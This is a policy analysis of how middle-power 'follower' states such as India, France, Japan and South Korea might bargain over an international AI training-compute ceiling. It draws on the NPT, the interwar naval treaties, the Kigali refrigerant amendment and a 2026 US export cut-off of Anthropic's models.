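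On the Geneva committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India argued that the nuclear powers should accept obligations to match everyone else's, but the final text required them only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. China had tested a bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and India had failed to get security guarantees that it trusted. The treaty's ban also covered nuclear explosions for civil engineering, an option India wanted to keep. Above all, the treaty gave permanent privileges to states that had tested before a date already eighteen months in the past when it opened for signature, so India had no way to qualify.

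India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and described the test as peaceful. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and India spent most of the next three decades cut off from international nuclear trade. It tested weapons in 1998. In 2008 the group granted it an exception, and India regained access to foreign reactors and fuel without joining the NPT. Despite its long exclusion from trade, India eventually obtained both the bomb and much of the technology that Article IV of the treaty was meant to provide to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

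India's objection would also apply to the Scher draft, because a higher ceiling would leave the American and Chinese vetoes in place. Jaishankar's defence of each nation's right to develop models also suggests that India would object.

### Refrigerants: the Kigali Amendment of 2016

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in air conditioners and refrigerators. They replaced chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including an intermediate group called HCFCs, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, reduces their production and consumption in steps. It measures each country's cuts against a baseline, mainly that country's average use over three named years. The seven fast followers fall into three groups.

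| Group | Fast followers in it | Baseline years | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | United Kingdom, France, Japan | 2011–2013 | 10% below baseline in 2019 | 85% below in 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | South Korea | 2020–2022 | Freeze at baseline in 2024 | 80% below in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies | India, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | 2024–2026 | Freeze at baseline in 2028 | 85% below in 2047 |

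South Korea is in the middle group because the Montreal Protocol still classes it as a developing country. Russia and four other former Soviet republics have slightly easier terms than the rest of the developed group.

India had asked for even more time. Its 2015 proposal set baseline years of 2028 to 2030 and a freeze in 2031. Fewer than one Indian household in ten had an air conditioner, and the government expected that to change quickly as incomes rose. It also worried about the price of substitutes, many of which American companies had patented. The Gulf states argued that manufacturers had not proved that the substitutes worked in extreme heat. The parties wanted a consensus, so the United States, the European Union and the African countries that preferred earlier dates could not outvote India and the Gulf states. The compromise was a separate group with later dates.

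A country gains more from a later baseline than from a later freeze. Postponing only the freeze lets it use more gas for a few years, but it must then return to the old level. With a later baseline, everything it adds in the meantime raises its limit for decades. Suppose two countries use the same amount of HFCs in 2021 and both increase it by 10 percent a year. If one has a 2020–2022 baseline, centred on 2021, and the other has a baseline centred on 2025, the second country's baseline will be about 46 percent higher because it includes four more years of growth (1.1^4 ≈ 1.46).

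The rule also rewards a country for using more gas during the baseline years. One extra tonne in 2025 raises the three-year average by a third of a tonne. Under India's schedule, the yearly limits from 2028 to 2046 add up to 16 times the baseline (four years at 100 percent, five at 90, five at 80 and five at 70). The extra tonne therefore entitles the country to about 5.3 more tonnes over that period.

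All developing countries received a further allowance in their baselines, which include 65 percent of an earlier limit on HCFCs, compared with 15 percent for most developed countries. This leaves them room to switch from HCFCs to HFCs before adopting something better. For India's group, the parties also agreed to review the available technology four or five years before their 2028 freeze and consider postponing it by another two years.

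Hot countries obtained a separate exemption for certain types of air conditioner. A country qualifies if, over ten consecutive years, it has an average of at least two months a year in which peak temperatures average more than 35°C. The 34 listed countries include Saudi Arabia and the Emirates but not India. Richer countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra cost of compliance for eligible developing countries.

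The Kigali Amendment fits the payoff model's prediction best. India and the Gulf states secured limits based on their expected use eight to ten years later, and in exchange accepted a slightly deeper final cut than China's.

### The same demands in an AI treaty

A delay clause might let any state that had never completed a run above 10^26 FLOP ignore the ceiling for two years. A follower whose largest possible training run started at 10^26 FLOP and tripled every year could train a model with 9×10^26 FLOP just before the delay ended. The Washington powers had to scrap their surplus battleships, but the Scher draft would let people keep using existing models. If that rule covered models trained during the delay, a short delay could be worth more to a follower than a somewhat higher ceiling.

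A clause modelled on Kigali would set a separate ceiling for each state, equal to its largest training run in specified years. Such a clause works badly when computing reach grows this fast. Suppose the treaty measured the leaders at signature, when their reach was about 3×10^27, and the follower four years later. The follower's reach would have grown 81-fold, to 8.1×10^27, giving it a higher ceiling than the United States or China, and neither would agree to that. At a threefold annual rate, postponing the follower's baseline by only four months gives it about the same 46 percent advantage that four years gave in the refrigerant example. A state could also inflate its baseline with one huge and useless training run, so negotiators would need to average several runs or use years that had already passed.

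An exemption based on the *Mutsu* clause would let a state finish one named model that was already in training. South Korea or France might want this if the treaty came into force during a national project. The leading states would probably ask for equivalent exemptions, and one more American training run could be far larger than the Korean or French run that prompted it.

An exemption for a particular purpose would be harder to write for AI models than for air conditioners, because inspectors can check a country's climate and the type of equipment. A general-purpose model trained largely on Hindi or Arabic would also learn to write software and answer questions about chemistry, so an exemption for national-language models would allow most of what a ceiling was meant to prevent. India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion in 1974 raised the same problem, because a nuclear device for digging canals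 can also be used as a weapon.

France's approach to submarines may be the most useful for a follower state with few chips. Such a state could accept a ceiling on the largest training runs, which it cannot afford anyway, and refuse any limit on fine-tuning, distillation or the speed of its data centres. The state would be wise to work out in advance which concessions it could make without loss, which Briand had not done. The leading states would have reason to worry about what developed outside the limit. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May recalls Hedley Bull's warning that the limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines.

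*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the closest existing proposal on technology access. Its "Secure Chips Agreement" would let countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The agency would also promote research and share benefits. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas even specialised nuclear goods have at least six manufacturers, so the threat to withhold supplies would be stronger than it was for reactors. For the same reason, a follower should want the clause to bind the suppliers. Article IV of the NPT promises the fullest possible exchange, but exporters decide what to sell, and they have long restricted enrichment and plutonium technology. A firmer AI clause would release a state from its ceiling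 if a supplier cut off its access to chips or models while the state was complying.

If such a clause worked, followers could own large clusters and use them for inference under inspection. They could then start a forbidden training run soon after leaving the treaty, much as Japan could with a nuclear weapons programme. That option would make followers more willing to accept a low ceiling, but the leaders would find it harder to trust.

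A state can be compensated with concessions as well as money. Japan accepted its lower ratio in return for a limit on American bases, because the bases would have made the larger American fleet more dangerous. An equivalent today might be an American promise not to install remote off-switches in exported chips, or a Chinese and American promise to keep supplying existing models. A fund like the one under the Montreal Protocol could pay for inspections and for converting training clusters to other work, but it would be hard to compensate a country for a model it never trained, since nobody knows what that model would have been worth.

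The Montreal Protocol's voting rules also offered protection. If the parties fail to reach consensus, they can tighten a schedule by a two-thirds vote, but that vote must include majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. A similar rule would let followers as a group block a lower threshold, which they could not do under the Scher draft.

### Where the comparison fails

The units these treaties limited, tons of battleship and tonnes of refrigerant, meant much the same at the end as at the beginning. Naval designers got more fighting power out of 35,000 tons during the 1930s, but the gain was small compared with what better algorithms add to a fixed amount of compute. Better cooling technology made the refrigerant limit easier to obey without making it less effective, because a new air conditioner could cool a room with no HFCs.

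A fixed ceiling on training compute already includes something like Kigali's allowance for growth, since everyone under it can build better models every year. A follower might therefore accept a lower ceiling than the naval and refrigerant cases suggest, if it stayed fixed. The main dispute could then be over revision rules, which were a secondary issue in 1922.

Fear might also make followers less demanding. Finke argues that governments accepted unusually intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger, and assumes that signatories of an AI treaty would see a comparable risk. But India understood the danger of nuclear war in 1968 as well as anyone, and a nuclear-armed neighbour was one of its reasons for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

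These three negotiations also all ended in treaties, which makes followers' bargaining look more successful than it usually is. At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, Britain and the United States quarrelled so badly over cruisers that, as Asada shows, the talks collapsed before anyone had seriously discussed Japan's demand for 70 percent. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. In the three negotiations that produced treaties, the leading powers wanted an agreement enough to make concessions for the others' consent. The United States has so far rejected global governance of AI, so followers have nobody to bargain with for concessions in return for their consent.

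## Strategic analysis: build, import, pool or restrain

The seven governments have no treaty to bargain over, but they still have to decide how to get advanced AI. Analysts urge them to buy it from the United States, pool resources for a joint model, make themselves valuable to one of the leaders, or restrain the leaders. The strategy a state chooses affects which treaty threshold it would prefer. Unless an analyst names a figure, the thresholds given for these strategies are inferred from the analysts' arguments.

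### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking for general release. By early June about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access to Mythos and used it to look for flaws in energy, water, health and telecoms systems. Those countries included France, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that it had blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

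On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or the latest version of Mythos. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Earlier American controls had covered chips and supercomputers, but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) describes this as the most sweeping restriction yet on foreign use of American models. Anthropic believed that officials had acted because someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards.

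The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of named organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address the security risks and work with officials on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. At first, only vetted American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had released its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration approved.

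The order came three days before the G7 summit at Évian. President Macron warned the other leaders that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight. Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India shared his concern and said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. Several delegations spoke with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* describes the aim as stronger cybersecurity defences against rivals such as China. The summit ended without an agreement, and Clubic reports that Washington also turned down a request for a bilateral exemption.

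French politicians from rival parties drew similar lessons. 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, which relays a Politico report, quotes the leader of the far-right National Rally as saying that nations without their own models would increasingly depend on other powers. Édouard Philippe, a centrist former prime minister and a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, wanted a law favouring European technology in public purchasing. France's policy of building national models could therefore survive a change of president. In Britain, Key (2026) asked in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* whether the country was prepared for being cut off from the latest technology.

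The cut-off gave governments a better argument for national models than for restraint. A French or Korean model may be weaker than Mythos, but Washington cannot switch it off by writing to an American company. Macron promised more money for French AI and Modi asked for access, and neither response would limit anyone's training. Some of the loudest warnings came from interested parties. Aidan Gomez, who called the order "a massive wake-up call", runs Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells itself as an alternative to the American companies. The order did not bring about Mistral's €3 billion funding round, since the talks were already under way.

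In the payoff model, unreliable access reduces an importer's benefit from the leaders' AI. With the model's illustrative values, the importer would stop opposing a ceiling on the leaders only if it expected to lose access more than a third of the time. Nineteen days is about 5 percent of a year, but a government might give the episode more weight than that because Washington is most likely to withhold the strongest models, and to do so in a crisis.

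The case for restraint is less direct. The order restricted who could use Anthropic's models but left the company free to train larger ones, so the leaders kept advancing while followers lost some of the benefit. A training ceiling would instead limit the leaders' progress and leave followers able to use existing models. The order also showed that the American government will restrict its own companies when it thinks a model is dangerous, even though it rejects global governance of AI.

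It should also make followers warier of a licensing threshold under American control. Officials imposed the licence requirement by private letter and withdrew it after talks with executives of a company valued at $965 billion. An Indian or Korean start-up waiting for American approval of a training run would have much less influence.

### Importing the best models

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had argued before the order that governments should buy frontier AI. *Import Imperatives* says that the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China promise to match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. National champions such as Mistral can follow at a distance by copying methods and distilling stronger models. But their costs rise with the leaders' costs, while most of the revenue may go to the most advanced developers.

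Leicht also worries that having a national champion can distort a government's judgement. A minister who has put a few hundred million into a champion will be tempted to wait another year or two before admitting that it has failed. In the meantime, the government may push companies and public offices to use the champion's product, even if those companies' foreign competitors have something better.

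Leicht would have governments negotiate long-term agreements with several foreign developers, covering both the state and private companies. The agreements should deal with three risks:

- A supplier may raise its prices, so customers need to be able to switch to another one.
- A supplier may ration access when chips are scarce, so a country should draw on data centres in several places and keep some of its own.
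- A supplier's government may cut off access altogether, so a country needs secure infrastructure for national security work and a weaker developer, at home or in a close ally, to fall back on.

Leicht compared a complete cut-off to a nuclear option, because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility for a long time. Washington then imposed one over a suspected flaw in a single product. This suggests that a cut-off takes much less provocation than Leicht assumed, and that having a fallback matters more. It doesn't refute the case for importing, since access returned within three weeks and no follower had a substitute ready. The Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which Leicht thought came closest to the right model, had already stalled.

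Some researchers still favoured importing after the order. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, said that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He wanted contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* makes the related argument that middle powers can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht had co-written a report for the same foundation on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, so part of the case for importing comes from people who also advise the exporting country.

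Only one of Leicht's two arguments gives an importer reason to oppose any ceiling. That argument is that better AI raises growth and improves public services, gains that any ceiling on the leaders would slow. The other is that a country with worse AI than its rivals loses markets and becomes easier to attack. A ceiling that every state obeyed would hold the rivals back too, so a government persuaded mainly by this second argument could accept a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP or lower.

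The lowest ceiling a country would accept depends on how much compute its fallback developer needs. Mistral's largest model probably took around 2×10^25 FLOP to train, so a country relying on Mistral for insurance would lose from a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and perhaps from one of 10^25.

### Pooling resources for a joint model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries that cannot reach the frontier alone can reach it together. Its 29 contributors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, who is listed first, is not the Abecassis who worked on the Scher draft.

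The *Blueprint* starts from a dilemma. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI becomes dependent on a supplier that can degrade the service, copy sensitive data or cut off access. If it holds back to avoid dependence, it grows weaker as others use AI in business, science and war. Seven months after the *Blueprint* appeared, Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign users, which supports its warning about access.

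The economic case for pooling rests on the cost of training, which is the same however many people use the model. Countries that share a model can split that cost instead of each paying it in full. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. The *Blueprint* projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of hardware for the leading cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Split evenly among the seven, the 2028 hardware would cost each just under $3 billion, more than twice India's whole sovereign AI budget.

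The members would have plenty of researchers to recruit. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Chips are a bigger problem. According to the *Blueprint*, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. If all 79,000 were in one place and ran at 40 percent utilisation, they would complete 2.7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" are to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. One equipped with GB200s could support a training run of nearly 9×10^26 FLOP.

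Analysts disagree about whether that would be enough. Chatham House recommends sharing as one of several routes for middle powers, but expects it to give the EU some autonomy and bargaining power without making it a frontier leader. Brookings similarly claims only that middle powers acting together can preserve meaningful agency. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, also quoted by The Decoder, says Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation it would need. Leicht, who elsewhere makes the case for imports, argues in an interview written up by Reed that allied democracies should build frontier models together. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, far more than the *Blueprint* does. The *Blueprint*'s figures cover one training run and one cluster, whereas a project that keeps up with the leaders has to replace its hardware repeatedly.

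A joint project would change what its members want from a treaty. Half of Leicht's $500 billion would buy about 4.6 gigawatts of data centres at Loughton's price. If built in one place, they could support a 100-day training run of almost 2×10^28 FLOP. The members would then want a ceiling above 10^27, the highest published so far, even though France is the only one of the seven whose largest working cluster may reach 10^26. A pool that could afford only one European gigafactory could accept 10^27.

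Timing would matter as much as the threshold. The members of a pool would have to sign a treaty before their project was finished, and a low ceiling that applied from the first day would leave them with expensive clusters they could not use for training. They could ask for a late start, as India did with refrigerants, or for an exemption for laboratories owned jointly by several states. But Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to stop at 10^25 FLOP while a consortium of their rivals went on to 10^27, unless they could join the consortium.

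The choice of partners also affects how easily the pool's members could agree on a threshold. *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, proposes combining India's engineers and start-ups with French low-carbon electricity and Japanese hardware. The three governments regulate AI very differently, and they would need a common position before negotiating with anyone else.

### Specialising, aligning and hedging

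Besides sharing, Chatham House describes three routes that need no frontier model. A state can specialise in something essential to the AI industry, align with one superpower, or hedge by combining several suppliers.

The best examples of specialisation are the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is among the seven, but South Korea's memory makers and Japan's suppliers of chipmaking equipment hold similar positions. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two such niches, gain powers to block foreign takeovers, and trade what they make for guaranteed access to models. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* similarly argues for controlling a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects.

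A state that specialises in supplying AI hardware has a commercial reason to want a high training ceiling, whatever size of model its own developers can train, because its firms earn more when customers build larger clusters. South Korea's memory makers, for example, would lose sales under a low ceiling. They would lose more under a cap on processing speed, which would also reduce demand for inference chips.

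An aligned state gives up some independence for favoured access to a superpower's technology, as the Emirates have done. Chatham House calls this a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide that access, and recommends written guarantees that state when the superpower may suspend it. The June order applied to all foreign nationals, so Emirati users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, despite their country's partnership with Washington. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that Britain, Japan, South Korea and others should help the United States beat China to superintelligence in return for continued access to its technology, but concedes that securing this reward would be hard.

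An aligned state largely adopts its patron's preferred threshold. While Washington rejects any global limit, its partners have little reason to propose one. If Washington and Beijing agreed on 10^24 FLOP, an aligned government would find it difficult to hold out for a higher threshold, although it could ask for compensation. It would then be hard to predict that government's vote from its hardware.

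Chatham House uses Japan as its example of hedging. Japan uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud services, works with domestic companies such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Open-weight models make hedging cheaper, because a country can adapt several of them and drop a supplier that becomes unreliable. A hedging state should care most about the rules on adapting existing models. It could accept a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP if developers could still publish weights and fine-tune other people's models, but the Scher draft's allowance of 10^23 FLOP for further training would restrict it considerably.

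### Restraining the leaders

Restraint is another way out of the *Blueprint*'s dilemma. Dependence and weakness both get worse because the leaders keep advancing, and a ceiling on their largest training runs would slow their advance. It would also cost followers far less than $500 billion. A government that thinks it can neither catch up nor count on American suppliers could reasonably conclude that its best option is to stop the gap from growing. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence has a further reason to favour restraint, because the danger would remain if it imported such a system or helped build one.

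Only this strategy's advocates give numbers, but Miotti and colleagues and the Scher team chose their ceilings to prevent a catastrophe, not to suit countries that are behind. A coalition of followers trying mainly to narrow the gap would want a ceiling of around 10^26 today, with no licensing below it, like the rival builder in the payoff model.

The chief objection to a ceiling is that follower states cannot impose one. A coalition that adopted a ceiling alone would bind its own developers and leave American and Chinese developers free, which is worse for its members than no treaty. Supporters of importing could add that a ceiling would deprive hospitals and businesses in follower states of better AI to guard against a danger that may not arise.

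As a smaller step, members of a coalition could refuse to buy or host models trained above a set amount of compute. The EU already attaches legal obligations to models sold there. American and Chinese developers would then lose customers by exceeding the limit, although they could still sell such models at home. States that build rival models might welcome the protection for their own companies, but a state that imports its models would in effect be imposing the June cut-off on itself.

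### How the best strategy depends on the future

The case for each strategy depends on a forecast of how AI will develop. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) sorts the possibilities by how fast the most advanced AI improves and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Combining the two gives four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

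Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. One or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy, because performance depends on vast amounts of compute and the developers have learned to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows. American security agencies have both the motive and the means to restrict the strongest models, and they push to do so. Winter-Levy sees the June restrictions as the beginnings of such a regime. For some countries, the best bet in this world is to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

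The table shows what a follower would probably want under each combination of the two variables. The thresholds are inferences and do not come from Carnegie.

| Progress | Gap between the best and cheap models | Situation of a follower | Ceiling it would probably want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large (Chokepoint World) | It cannot catch up, and Washington may refuse it the best models | At its own national reach, as early as possible |
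| Fast | Small | It can get powerful models cheaply, and so can criminals and hostile states | Low and falling over time, if it fears misuse more than it values the models |
| Slow | Large | It has time to catch up, and contracts for access are worth negotiating | None if access is secure; otherwise at the reach it expects in several years |
| Slow | Small | Cheap models meet most of its needs | High or none, with few inspections |

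Followers have the most reason to want a ceiling when progress is fast and the gap is large, but that is also when leaders have the least reason to accept one. The United States would be giving up a growing advantage over both China and its own allies. If the gap is small, the leaders have less to lose and more to fear from models that anyone can run, so a treaty might be easier to agree. It would also need tight limits on distillation and fine-tuning.

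A treaty would change both variables. A ceiling on training slows the leaders and lets cheaper models catch up, which makes Chokepoint World less likely. A government worried about that scenario could support a ceiling as insurance before knowing whether the gap will grow, but it would want the ceiling to last only as long as the danger.

The *Blueprint* put open models about three months behind closed ones in some abilities and more than six months behind overall, while Leicht describes them as usually a generation behind. Both expected security concerns to limit what developers publish. The June order makes such limits seem more likely, since a government willing to keep Fable 5 from foreign subscribers is unlikely to let a company publish the weights of a stronger model. Chinese developers might continue to publish their weights, but a country that relied on them would be trusting Beijing's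 policy instead of Washington's.

### Could followers move Washington or Beijing?

Winter-Levy and colleagues consider leverage over the supply chain valuable in almost every scenario. Followers could use it to demand access or to demand that the leaders accept a ceiling. Withholding chipmaking inputs looks like the most forceful threat. Nvidia could not make nearly as many AI chips as it does now without South Korean memory, and Japan could disrupt production further upstream.

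Such a threat would work slowly because it affects chips that nobody has made yet. The *Blueprint* counted 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States. If one developer could use them all in one place, they would complete 3.7×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. An embargo could slow the leaders' growth beyond that level, but it could not bring them down to 10^26 FLOP. Washington could retaliate with tariffs or by refusing to sell the finished chips, which would hit the followers' own projects first. Export controls already keep many of the best chips and tools from China, so followers have less to withhold from Beijing.

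Middle powers' markets give them some influence over American companies, which need foreign customers to pay for their data centres. The Hindustan Times article proposes that middle powers credibly threaten to switch to open-weight models or to RISC-V, an open standard for designing chips. The threat to switch models is at least plausible, since Mistral already runs a Chinese model on its servers. It works better against Washington than against Beijing, because the open models a customer would switch to are largely Chinese.

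The June cut-off was a partial test of this kind of influence. France, India, Canada and the European Commission all objected, but Ghaffary and Eastland attribute the reversal mainly to Anthropic satisfying the White House about security. The allies do not appear to have threatened anything, so the episode is better evidence that complaints have limited effect than that leverage does.

Hosting gives the Emirates, and increasingly Saudi Arabia, another form of influence, because they control the land and power supply of sites that American companies use. France hopes to join them. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, responded to the order by promoting the country's abundant low-carbon electricity to attract data centres. A host could threaten to disconnect a tenant that exceeded a treaty limit. But the tenant would still have its model weights and its American sites, and other companies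 would be more reluctant to rent from that host.

The followers with the most leverage thus also have the strongest commercial reasons to avoid a low ceiling. South Korea sells memory for large clusters, and the Emirates rent out space for them. Both are likely to use their position to secure chips and access for themselves. Britain's government has sounded more worried about losing control of AI than any other in the group, but its AI Security Institute gives it expertise rather than anything it could withhold. A coalition for restraint would need South Korea to use threats to make its memory makers' best customers buy less memory.
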